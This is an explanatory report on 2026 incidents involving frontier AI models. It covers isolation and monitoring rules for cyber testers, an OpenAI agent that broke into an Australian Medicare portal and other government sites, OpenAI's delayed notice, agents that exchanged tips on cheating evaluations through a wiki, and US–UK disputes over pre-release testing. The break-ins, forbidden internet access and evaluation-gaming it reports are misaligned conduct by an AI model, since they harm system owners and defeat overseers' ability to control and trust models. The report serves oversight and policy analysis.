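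Better coordination would not have made the models behave well in either case. A sealed range would have contained Mythos 5, but it might also have hidden the problem, because Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Those tests had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

AISI reassured the public that the configurations it had tested were not commercially available. But as iTnews pointed out, Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work without the safeguards built into its general product. Those organisations could have a similar accident if they give the model a difficult task and an open connection.

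### New rules for testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber testing of unreleased models after the incidents. When it resumed, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic said it was following these practices too.

- **Isolation.** The range has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model itself.
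- **Trial escapes.** Before the real test, the tester has the model look for ways out of the range, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment.
- **A solvable task.** The tester confirms that the model can reach the flag by permitted means.
- **Explicit limits.** The prompt states which targets and actions the exercise allows. It gives limits as orders ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the network.
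- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the limits follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. It ends the run and alerts a person if the model breaks them.

The rule about orders addresses Anthropic's mistake, but the experiments with reminders suggest that it is among the weaker protections. Isolation and live monitoring are more promising because they don't depend on the model's cooperation. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also tells testers to practise emergency shutdowns and to use short-lived login credentials that they can quickly cancel.

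AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and strengthened its security with help from the NCSC. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. AISI also introduced live monitoring and extra checks that the intended solution works. By 1 October, the date of UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had resumed most of its testing.

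These rules make tests less realistic. A model that could do serious damage with tools from the internet may look less capable on a sealed test range, and the company may then release it with weaker safeguards. Anthropic still allows internet-connected tests of unreleased models in some cases, after working with the tester to assess whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

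Anthropic's August practices covered unreleased models, so they left out organisations already using Mythos 5 in their work, for which Anthropic was preparing separate practices. UK AISI wants to help develop shared standards but does not seek to impose requirements on companies, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The incidents also raised questions about liability, the news site The Record reported in August. Anthropic's practices do not cover who compensates an outsider whose systems a model damages.

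The list also doesn't say who should do the check that failed at Irregular. Anthropic wrote that the isolated configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins". It probably meant by the testing partner, since it wrote the practices for partners, but it had relied on a partner's range before. It would take little effort to name one person to try the connection before each test and another, at the other company, who has to see the result before the model starts.

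## The three-month delay in telling Australia about an OpenAI agent, 2026

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and about four weeks after learning of it. Anthropic had begun contacting victims within three days of identifying the incidents it found in July.

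The website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, gives researchers, journalists and the public totals such as government spending on a type of medicine. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent ran on an experimental model, meant only for internal use, that lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into a non-public part of the website and searched there without authorisation.

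### From the portal to the prime minister

On 23 November Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Most of the dates below come from the timeline of those documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The dates of the call to the Signals Directorate and the first contact with OpenAI come from the Guardian's reporting, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays. All times are Australian.

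| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent broke into the portal. It was still 18 June in the United States. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally. |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity team found the email in its daily check of the inbox. |
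| 14 September | The team began checking whether the weakness was real. Its head alerted other technology executives in the agency. |
| 15 September | The team confirmed the weakness. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and electronic intelligence agency. |
| About 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute. |
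| 22 September | Services Australia contacted OpenAI for details for the first time. |
| 24 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach in New York, where it was still 23 September. |

OpenAI didn't know about the breach for the first 55 of the 84 days. It then knew for 29 days before it told Services Australia, which had noticed nothing. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier runs, a search prompted by another break-in, in July, at the AI platform Hugging Face. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

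The warning then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. It went unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, although the agency had a 24-hour security centre. The team found it on a Friday afternoon and started testing the weakness on Monday. The Signals Directorate heard on Tuesday, but the officials who coordinate the government's response to cyber incidents apparently did not hear for about four more days.

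OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email. The agency took 12 days to ask for details, and Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing that same day, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). In the released messages, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

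OpenAI had a much faster way to tell Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and later said Altman had not mentioned the breach. Altman may not have known about it. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon told parliament communication within OpenAI about the breach "could have been much better".

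### What the agents reached

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. It did retrieve internal files, login credentials and aggregate statistics, and it wrote files to the server. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive".

OpenAI's account changed. On 10 September it emailed the agency that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Albanese correctly said that the agent had written files, and OpenAI had told Services Australia about a small test file two weeks earlier. But OpenAI's first public statement mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names, so Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026)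 treated his claim as poorly supported.

Early reports said that three other government systems might be compromised. By OpenAI's later account, the results varied:

- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime-mapping tool and obtained configuration data and operational logs, but no individual's crime records.
- At Victoria's health department, agents obtained reporting settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI could not tell how much of this the department had meant to be accessible.
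- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get past the access controls and failed. The figures they downloaded appear to have been public.

By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites.

### A security tip or news of a break-in

By the rough test used for the other cases, the break-in was not a coordination failure, because neither OpenAI nor the agency knew about it in June and so neither could have warned the other. The delay after 12 August fits much better. Services Australia would presumably have acted in August if it had known what OpenAI knew, since the government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems once it knew.

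OpenAI and Services Australia were only loosely allied. Both wanted the portal to be secure, but they seem to have had no agreement on how a developer should report its own agent's break-in, so OpenAI improvised. Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. They wrote to the address that outside researchers use to report weaknesses.

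An agency that receives a tip about a security weakness normally checks that the weakness exists before alerting senior staff. That is sensible when the sender has only found the weakness, but in this case OpenAI's agent had already used it to get in. OpenAI said so in the email, yet the agency spent its first working days testing the weakness and did not ask what the agent had done. Each side was following a routine that was reasonable for a different kind of message, and either could have corrected the mistake with a phone call.

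Silence also suited OpenAI, which was keeping quiet about another incident at the time. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company's agents had spent about two months using a little-visited programming site to exchange tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to stay quiet, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The email to Services Australia followed within days of the Reuters story.

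The timing is suspicious, but it is little evidence that OpenAI meant to hide the breach. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents by October, and Australia may simply have been one of the later ones. A company determined to hide the breach would also not have written to an agency that was unlikely ever to discover it. But embarrassment may well have made OpenAI more willing to investigate at length before telling Australia, and better contact details would not fix that.

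### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

The July break-in at Hugging Face began during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. Comparing it with the Australian case helps separate three tasks: noticing a break-in, working out whose agent was responsible, and telling the victim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates for the Hugging Face case.

| | Hugging Face | Services Australia |
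|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 10 to 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim noticed | By 16 July | Not before OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Three days later, unusual activity inside OpenAI's network set off an alarm there. By then the threat was long contained and the FBI knew about it, people familiar with the investigation said, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection. In the Australian case, attribution was easy because OpenAI found the break-in in its own records, but it took four weeks to give notice.

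Attribution matters because the developer can stop an agent, while a victim can usually only shut it out. From 13 to 19 July, OpenAI's agents were also breaking further into the company's own research systems. OpenAI might have stopped them three days sooner if someone there had read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July and checked whether the company's own tests were responsible.

OpenAI had some reason to check, because in late May an internal team had seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how significant the team's observation was, so the company repaired the affected system and resumed testing. One office had information that the office making the decision needed, much as in the NATO custody case.

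OpenAI estimates that its existing monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if they had been running on those tests. Outsiders have had little chance to check such claims. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated, but OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days at its offices, Nolan reports.

### Duties to notify

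In June 2026, no rule seems to have clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. Australia's main federal reporting schemes require the victim to report. Under the Privacy Act, organisations that hold personal information must report serious data breaches, and under a separate law, operators of critical infrastructure must report cyberattacks on that infrastructure. Neither law helps much when the victim hasn't noticed the breach, and this breach exposed no personal information.

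Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said frontier AI companies had largely ignored how existing cybersecurity frameworks applied to their work, White reports. She was speaking generally and did not identify a notification duty that OpenAI had broken. Albanese's inquiry was to consider a separate question, whether the break-in itself was a crime.

The United States had no federal law requiring disclosure either. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed there so far would not cover such events. California's law, for example, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but it defines them mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk.

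The European Union's AI Act came closest to setting a useful deadline. According to Nolan, it requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. Counting from 12 August, the 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But a breach of aggregate statistics may not qualify as serious, and the report would go to the EU's AI Office, so a developer could meet the deadline without the Australian government hearing about the breach.

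OpenAI had little published policy of its own to follow. In early September it said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after it had emailed Services Australia. The framework is voluntary and mainly covers informing researchers, policymakers and the public. Telling the owner of a compromised computer is more urgent and needs its own deadline.

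### What Australia and OpenAI changed

The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review of the breach. In October it was considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and it intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a reporting requirement.

If the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, such a rule would shorten only part of the delay. A three-day limit would have brought the warning forward by 26 days, but it would not have affected the 55 days before OpenAI discovered the incident. To shorten those, developers have to monitor their agents while they run. Reports also have to go to someone who will act on them quickly. If OpenAI could have met the deadline by writing to an inbox that staff check once a day, the rule would have done little to speed the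 news from there to the prime minister's office.

OpenAI says it now reports such incidents immediately. It has also restricted its research models' network access, expanded monitoring and set clearer rules on who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes should help with detection, which accounted for most of the delay, though OpenAI has published little evidence yet of how well they work.

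### Telling the victim early or investigating first

Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the organisations affected. This is a reasonable aim. The company was searching about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, and some of what it found was harmless. An immediate warning to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, for example, would have sent staff looking for a break-in that had failed. An early warning can also leak, and criminals can use a description of an unfixed security flaw.

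Whether waiting makes sense depends mainly on how long the investigation will take. Let *p* be the chance that a suspected break-in is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm, *h* the cost of each day that a real break-in goes unreported, and *d* the length of the investigation in days. Immediate notice costs $(1-p)F$ on average, and waiting costs $phd$. Immediate notice is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + hd}$$

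Suppose a false alarm does as much harm as five days of delay. If the investigation will take one day, the developer should wait to notify unless it is at least 83 percent sure there was a breach. If it will take 29 days, 15 percent is enough. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, so it was presumably far above that level.

The calculation makes waiting look better than it is because it assumes that the investigation gets everything right. OpenAI's investigation got at least the credentials wrong. An agency that learns an intruder may have its passwords can change them the same day, without knowing how the intruder got them. Services Australia also knew things that OpenAI did not, such as which files were sensitive and what else the credentials gave access to, so the two would probably have understood the breach sooner by working together.

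Kwon came round to this view, telling parliament that it was better to inform people even with partial information. The obvious compromise is to send a short alert, marked as provisional, within a day or so and a full report later. Services Australia would also have found such an alert easier to recognise as urgent if it had opened with the fact that an OpenAI agent had broken in.

### If the agent had still been active

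OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had kept any access to the portal. The delay therefore did no known damage, although the weakness stayed open to anyone else who found it. The effects of a similar delay while an agent was still active can only be inferred.

The agent took about an hour to break into the Medicare portal. At Hugging Face, agents went from their first access to broad control of several systems in about two days. An active agent working at that speed could have done most of its damage before Services Australia's staff opened the email, and long before the news reached the prime minister's office. The 29 days that OpenAI spent investigating would have been a far worse delay, because OpenAI was the only organisation able to stop the agent at its source and would have spent that time preparing a report.

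Closing the portal might not have been enough to stop the agent. It had turned to Services Australia after failing to get what it was looking for from another agency, so if it was still active when it lost access, it might have tried yet another. The government would have had to warn many agencies at once, and some of the officials best placed to do that were among the last to hear about the agent.

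An agent that stayed longer would also have been easier to notice. Hugging Face detected a large intrusion within days without OpenAI's help, whereas the Medicare break-in was small and brief. A patient agent that imitated an ordinary user of the website would have been harder to catch than either.

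## Who tests American models before release: Washington and London, 2026

Unlike OpenAI and Services Australia, which had no agreement on how to report a break-in, the American and British institutes that test frontier models had agreed in 2024 to work together. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute until the United States had tested them.

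Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed the agreement on 1 April 2024. Their institutes would test models together, share what they learned and consider exchanging staff. The institutes tested two models before release, and published joint results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

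The agreement could not guarantee that either institute would have models to test, because companies owned them. AISI, the British institute, gets early access only if a company volunteers it (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Most of these companies are American, so Washington can influence what they volunteer.

The American institute has changed its name twice since 2024 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. It made further testing agreements with companies in spring 2026.

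### Washington takes more control

In June 2026 the Commerce Department worried that users could get round the safeguards on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the government barred foreign users from both. Anthropic then suspended the models for everybody, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. The government later lifted the restrictions, and by late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running Mythos 5 in the tests that reached real computers. But *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the ban left a fear that other countries could lose access to the best models without warning.

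Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose which organisations got their most powerful models first. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC the administration was now making this choice. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government does not approve companies' releases. Both statements could be true, since the government could choose who gets a model first without deciding whether the company may sell it.

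In August the administration drew up a framework for testing frontier models before release but did not publish it, so British officials could not look up whether American testing had to come first.

### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to add others, including international partners, as quickly as possible.

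*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision worried people in AISI and elsewhere in the British government. The government was much calmer in public, where the Cabinet Office said AISI continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic".

On 24 September Politico reported the White House's request to Anthropic and OpenAI. The request had come from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

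On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that companies could again give AISI early access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that the newspaper attributed the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

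### Which models AISI tested

The American official's description of a standing policy is hard to reconcile with the testing of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released that model on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report dated the same day, has sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it, so AISI must have had the model before the public did.

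One possible explanation is that American testers had already finished with Astra. The policy put American testers first but did not exclude Britain altogether, so AISI could still test a model before launch if the Americans finished quickly. The policy may instead have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested. Nobody has published the date of the request, so it is also unclear whether Anthropic held Mythos 5.1 back because of it. Butcher writes that Anthropic did, whereas Politico said only that the company appeared to have agreed so far.

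| Model | Released in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Apparently not |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Almost certainly |

The entry for 22 September is based on *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which connects the request with the models launched that day. Neither company confirmed this. AISI's October paper on the July incident includes results for Opus 5.5, so AISI did eventually get to study that model.

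The evidence of pre-release testing is better for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI published *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of the release. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of it four days later, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), has a section on misalignment that AISI had found. OpenAI could have added those findings after the launch, but AISI would have had to do the work in less than a week.

AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, which required OpenAI's help. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the target as an imitation company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model broke in on all 12 attempts. AISI published its report on 1 December and did not say when it had received the model.

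At least one American company therefore seems to have resumed early access after the reversal. There is no comparable public evidence on whether Anthropic gave early access to its November models.

### Whether any model had less testing

Mythos 5.1 had one fewer government tester than Anthropic's earlier models. This is the clearest evidence that the dispute reduced testing, but it isn't very strong, because American organisations vetted the model and may have done more than usual in AISI's absence. Nobody has publicly traced any harm to the lack of AISI testing.

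AISI may also have been able to examine much of the model after its release. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, and Fable 5.1 was available for general use. But AISI prefers to measure a model's full ability with the safeguards off, as it did in July, and Anthropic withheld the version with fewer safeguards.

AISI would also lose time. If it receives a model on the day of release, it can still publish a good report, but criminals may already be using the model by the time the British government reads that report.

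### National security on both sides

Washington wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a serious reason, because a model that can break into a well-built network gives its first users an advantage, and a government would want to repair its own networks before more people have the model. AISI's tests in July had also let models attack outsiders, which might make an American official cautious, although none of the officials quoted in these reports mentioned this.

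It is less clear that keeping a model from AISI would protect American systems much. Britain is a close ally and has no evident wish to attack them. The greater danger is that a hostile state steals the model, which it could do from the company itself. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop such a theft. British testers might also find weaknesses in software that both governments use, and delaying their access would then leave American systems exposed for longer.

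Britain had a similar worry about its own networks. Narayan was preparing a speech arguing that AI companies must improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. The heads of Britain's intelligence agencies had reportedly warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists could use AI to attack sensitive infrastructure. When AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, the National Cyber Security Centre said organisations needed to reassess their resilience immediately. Early access lets such agencies prepare before a model is widely available.

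The two governments also disagreed about regulation. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international safety standards. President Trump preferred to let American developers largely police themselves, as they promised to do in the White House Accord that September. An administration with that view might not want a foreign institute's findings to justify new rules, but no one involved in the request gave this as a motive.

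### A choice with some confusion around it

By the rough test used for the other cases, the September request was mainly a deliberate choice. Washington knew that AISI would have to wait, and wanted it to. Even if everyone had fully known each other's plans, American officials could still have preferred to secure their own systems first. The Skybolt dispute was similar in this respect, because the governments disagreed about the substance and also misread each other.

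The two sides may have understood the existing arrangement differently. The American official believed US-first testing already applied to every new frontier model. AISI had recently tested Astra before launch and had reason to think its usual access continued. These beliefs could not both be true if the policy barred AISI from seeing a model before American testing ended and AISI saw Astra before then. A published framework would have corrected whichever side was wrong. Trump and Burnham met in New York two days before Politico's report, so the governments had an easy opportunity to discuss the matter, though it isn't publicly known whether they did.

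The quick reversal and the word "lobbying" are consistent with either explanation. Perhaps Narayan told the Americans something they had not considered, such as how AISI protects the models it receives, and they realised that the delay was unnecessary. That would make the request look more like a coordination failure. But he may instead have offered something in return, or persuaded them that the quarrel was doing too much harm, which would make it an ordinary bargain between governments with different interests.

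### When two testers are worse than one

The obvious argument for letting AISI test a model as well as CAISSI is that one may find what the other misses. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and an institute working alone has a 0.7 chance of finding it. If a second institute is equally good and works independently, the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw is

$$1-(1-0.7)^2 = 0.91$$

Now suppose that each institute does less because it knows the other is also testing. If each has only a 0.4 chance of finding the flaw, the chance for the pair is

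$$1-(1-0.4)^2 = 0.64$$

This is worse than one institute testing properly. Two institutes do better than that one only if each has more than about a 0.45 chance of finding the flaw. With three institutes, the threshold falls to about 0.33, so each member of a larger group can be less thorough before the group does worse than the single tester, but members of larger groups may also be less thorough.

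Scott Sagan described this problem among guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He added that a single cause can defeat several protections at once and, like Perrow, that people who feel safer may take more risks. For example, an AI company might release a model with weaker safeguards because two governments have tested it.

Both institutes can fail for the same reason, such as a shared method. If they use the same questions about pathogens, for example, both could miss a danger that the questions don't cover. In the following table, each institute still finds 70 percent of all flaws when it works hard and 40 percent when it relaxes, but some flaws are invisible to both.

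| Flaws that neither institute's methods can detect | Found by the pair if both work hard | Found by the pair if both relax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 64% |
| 10% | 86% | 62% |
| 20% | 79% | 60% |
| 30% | 70% | 57% |

In the last row, a second institute adds nothing even if it works hard, because each institute already finds everything the shared methods can detect. Close cooperation on a common approach makes their results easier to compare, but AISI is probably most useful to Washington when it tests in ways that CAISI doesn't.

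There is no evidence that either institute makes less effort because of the other, and the figure of 0.4 is invented. Experiments on the volunteer's dilemma suggest that individuals do less in larger groups, but the participants were not professional testers whose reputations depended on finding flaws.

The calculation also suggests how the September request could have done more harm than it apparently did. If CAISSI knows that AISI is excluded, it can return to full effort and find the flaw with a probability of 0.7. But if CAISSI still believes that AISI is testing, its probability stays at 0.4, with no second tester. This is the worst outcome, and it results entirely from the mistaken belief. CAISSI probably knew, because Washington made the request. Other allies who assumed that AISI had tested Mythos 5.1 would have remained mistaken until the press reported otherwise on about 9 September.

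Agreeing on who tests for what removes much of the institutes' temptation to relax. Suppose each institute covers half of the possible flaws and, by concentrating on that half, finds 85 percent of them. Together they find 85 percent of the total, which is less than the ideal 91 percent but much better than 64 percent. Each institute also knows what the other is not checking.

### What an extra tester found in GPT-6.2 Astra

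SecureBio, a research organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, shows what an additional tester can do. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received several versions of the model on 26 October. In one, OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that block dangerous biological requests, so only the model's own training could make it refuse.

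SecureBio asked this version for help with evading screening, and it rarely refused. Earlier models had been more cautious in the same situation. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

The versions with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have seen the flaw, and OpenAI might have found it without help. But the model was meant to have two layers of protection against such requests and for a time had only one. An outside tester noticed this, which is good evidence for having more than one tester.

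SecureBio's dates also help to explain why the order of testing matters.

| Days after SecureBio received the model | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | SecureBio reported its first findings. |
| 11 | OpenAI supplied updated versions. |
| 18 | SecureBio delivered its final report. |
| 22 | OpenAI released the model. |

If a government had insisted on testing the model alone for the first 14 of those 22 days, a second tester working at SecureBio's speed would still have had time to report the flaw. But at the same pace, OpenAI's correction would have arrived three days after the release. A rule that American testers go first can therefore have almost the same effect as excluding the British, unless the companies allow more time or the Americans finish quickly.

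CAISI may struggle to test models quickly. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Other American agencies may also help with testing, but a US-first rule would still make AISI wait for the less well-funded CAISI.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI's position within the American government became less clear during 2026. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. Since then the head of its parent institute has also served as its acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

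On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

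The Associated Press added in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the arrangement think it could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money. That is a reasonable argument, because a testing centre is also of little use if officials ignore it. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISSI result.

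Cairncross's office had asked the companies to keep their models from AISI. Under the arrangement, Cairncross would also supervise people who run the American tests that AISI was supposed to wait for. If CAISI then told London that a model was safe, a British official might reasonably wonder whether the message reflected a technical finding or a political decision.

### How much a favourable result is worth

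An ally can use another country's test result only if it knows how the tester would have behaved had the result been bad. Suppose that one model in five has a serious flaw, that CAISSI finds 70 percent of such flaws, and that it never reports a flaw that isn't there. If it reports everything it finds, the chance that a model with a clean report is still flawed is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8} \approx 7\%$$

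If somebody suppresses half of the flaws the test finds, the chance that a model with a clean report is flawed doubles to about 14 percent. If somebody suppresses all of them, the chance is 20 percent, the same as before the test, so the ally learns nothing from the report.

A British official who receives a clean report can't tell which of these situations produced it. Even if CAISI's staff are honest, their report loses value once an ally suspects that someone above them can change it. A bad result remains more credible, since an administration that wants to help its companies has little reason to invent a flaw in an American model.

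If the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its tests, other researchers could check the methods and notice if an expected report failed to appear. It could also privately give Britain's AI Security Institute the test transcripts, or let the institute repeat a few of the tests.

AISI isn't fully independent either. It is part of a government department, and a minister may want to avoid offending companies that invest in Britain. It also needs those companies' permission to test their next model, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. But it has published findings that embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is better evidence of its independence than its formal position within government.

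## What the allied AI agreements of 2026 commit their members to

When Washington asked companies to keep new models from AISI, neither government could point to a published rule about who tests first. Governments and companies then signed or renewed four AI agreements between 29 September and mid-November 2026, but none seems to contain such a rule.

### Who signed what

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Two weeks later, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership between their AI institutes, according to *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

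Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The full text is in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

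Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI depends on. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and the number had grown to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF, a Washington think tank. In November ten governments signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

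The agreements have fewer members in common than one might expect among allies. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in both the accord and the Paris Declaration. Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and the United States did not sign the declaration. Pax Silica, which covers supply chains, is the only one of these agreements that includes both the United States and the United Kingdom. It is also the only one that includes both the United States and Australia, although an American company's agent had broken into an Australian government website that June.

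### Promises to act and promises to explore

The Paris signatories "commit", "agree", "affirm" and "recognize", but they never use "shall", the usual word for a duty in a treaty. Their most concrete promise is to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository of them, though they set no date for either.

They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This commitment may be weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the authorities having such standards. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the main authority is the American government, which has preferred voluntary promises.

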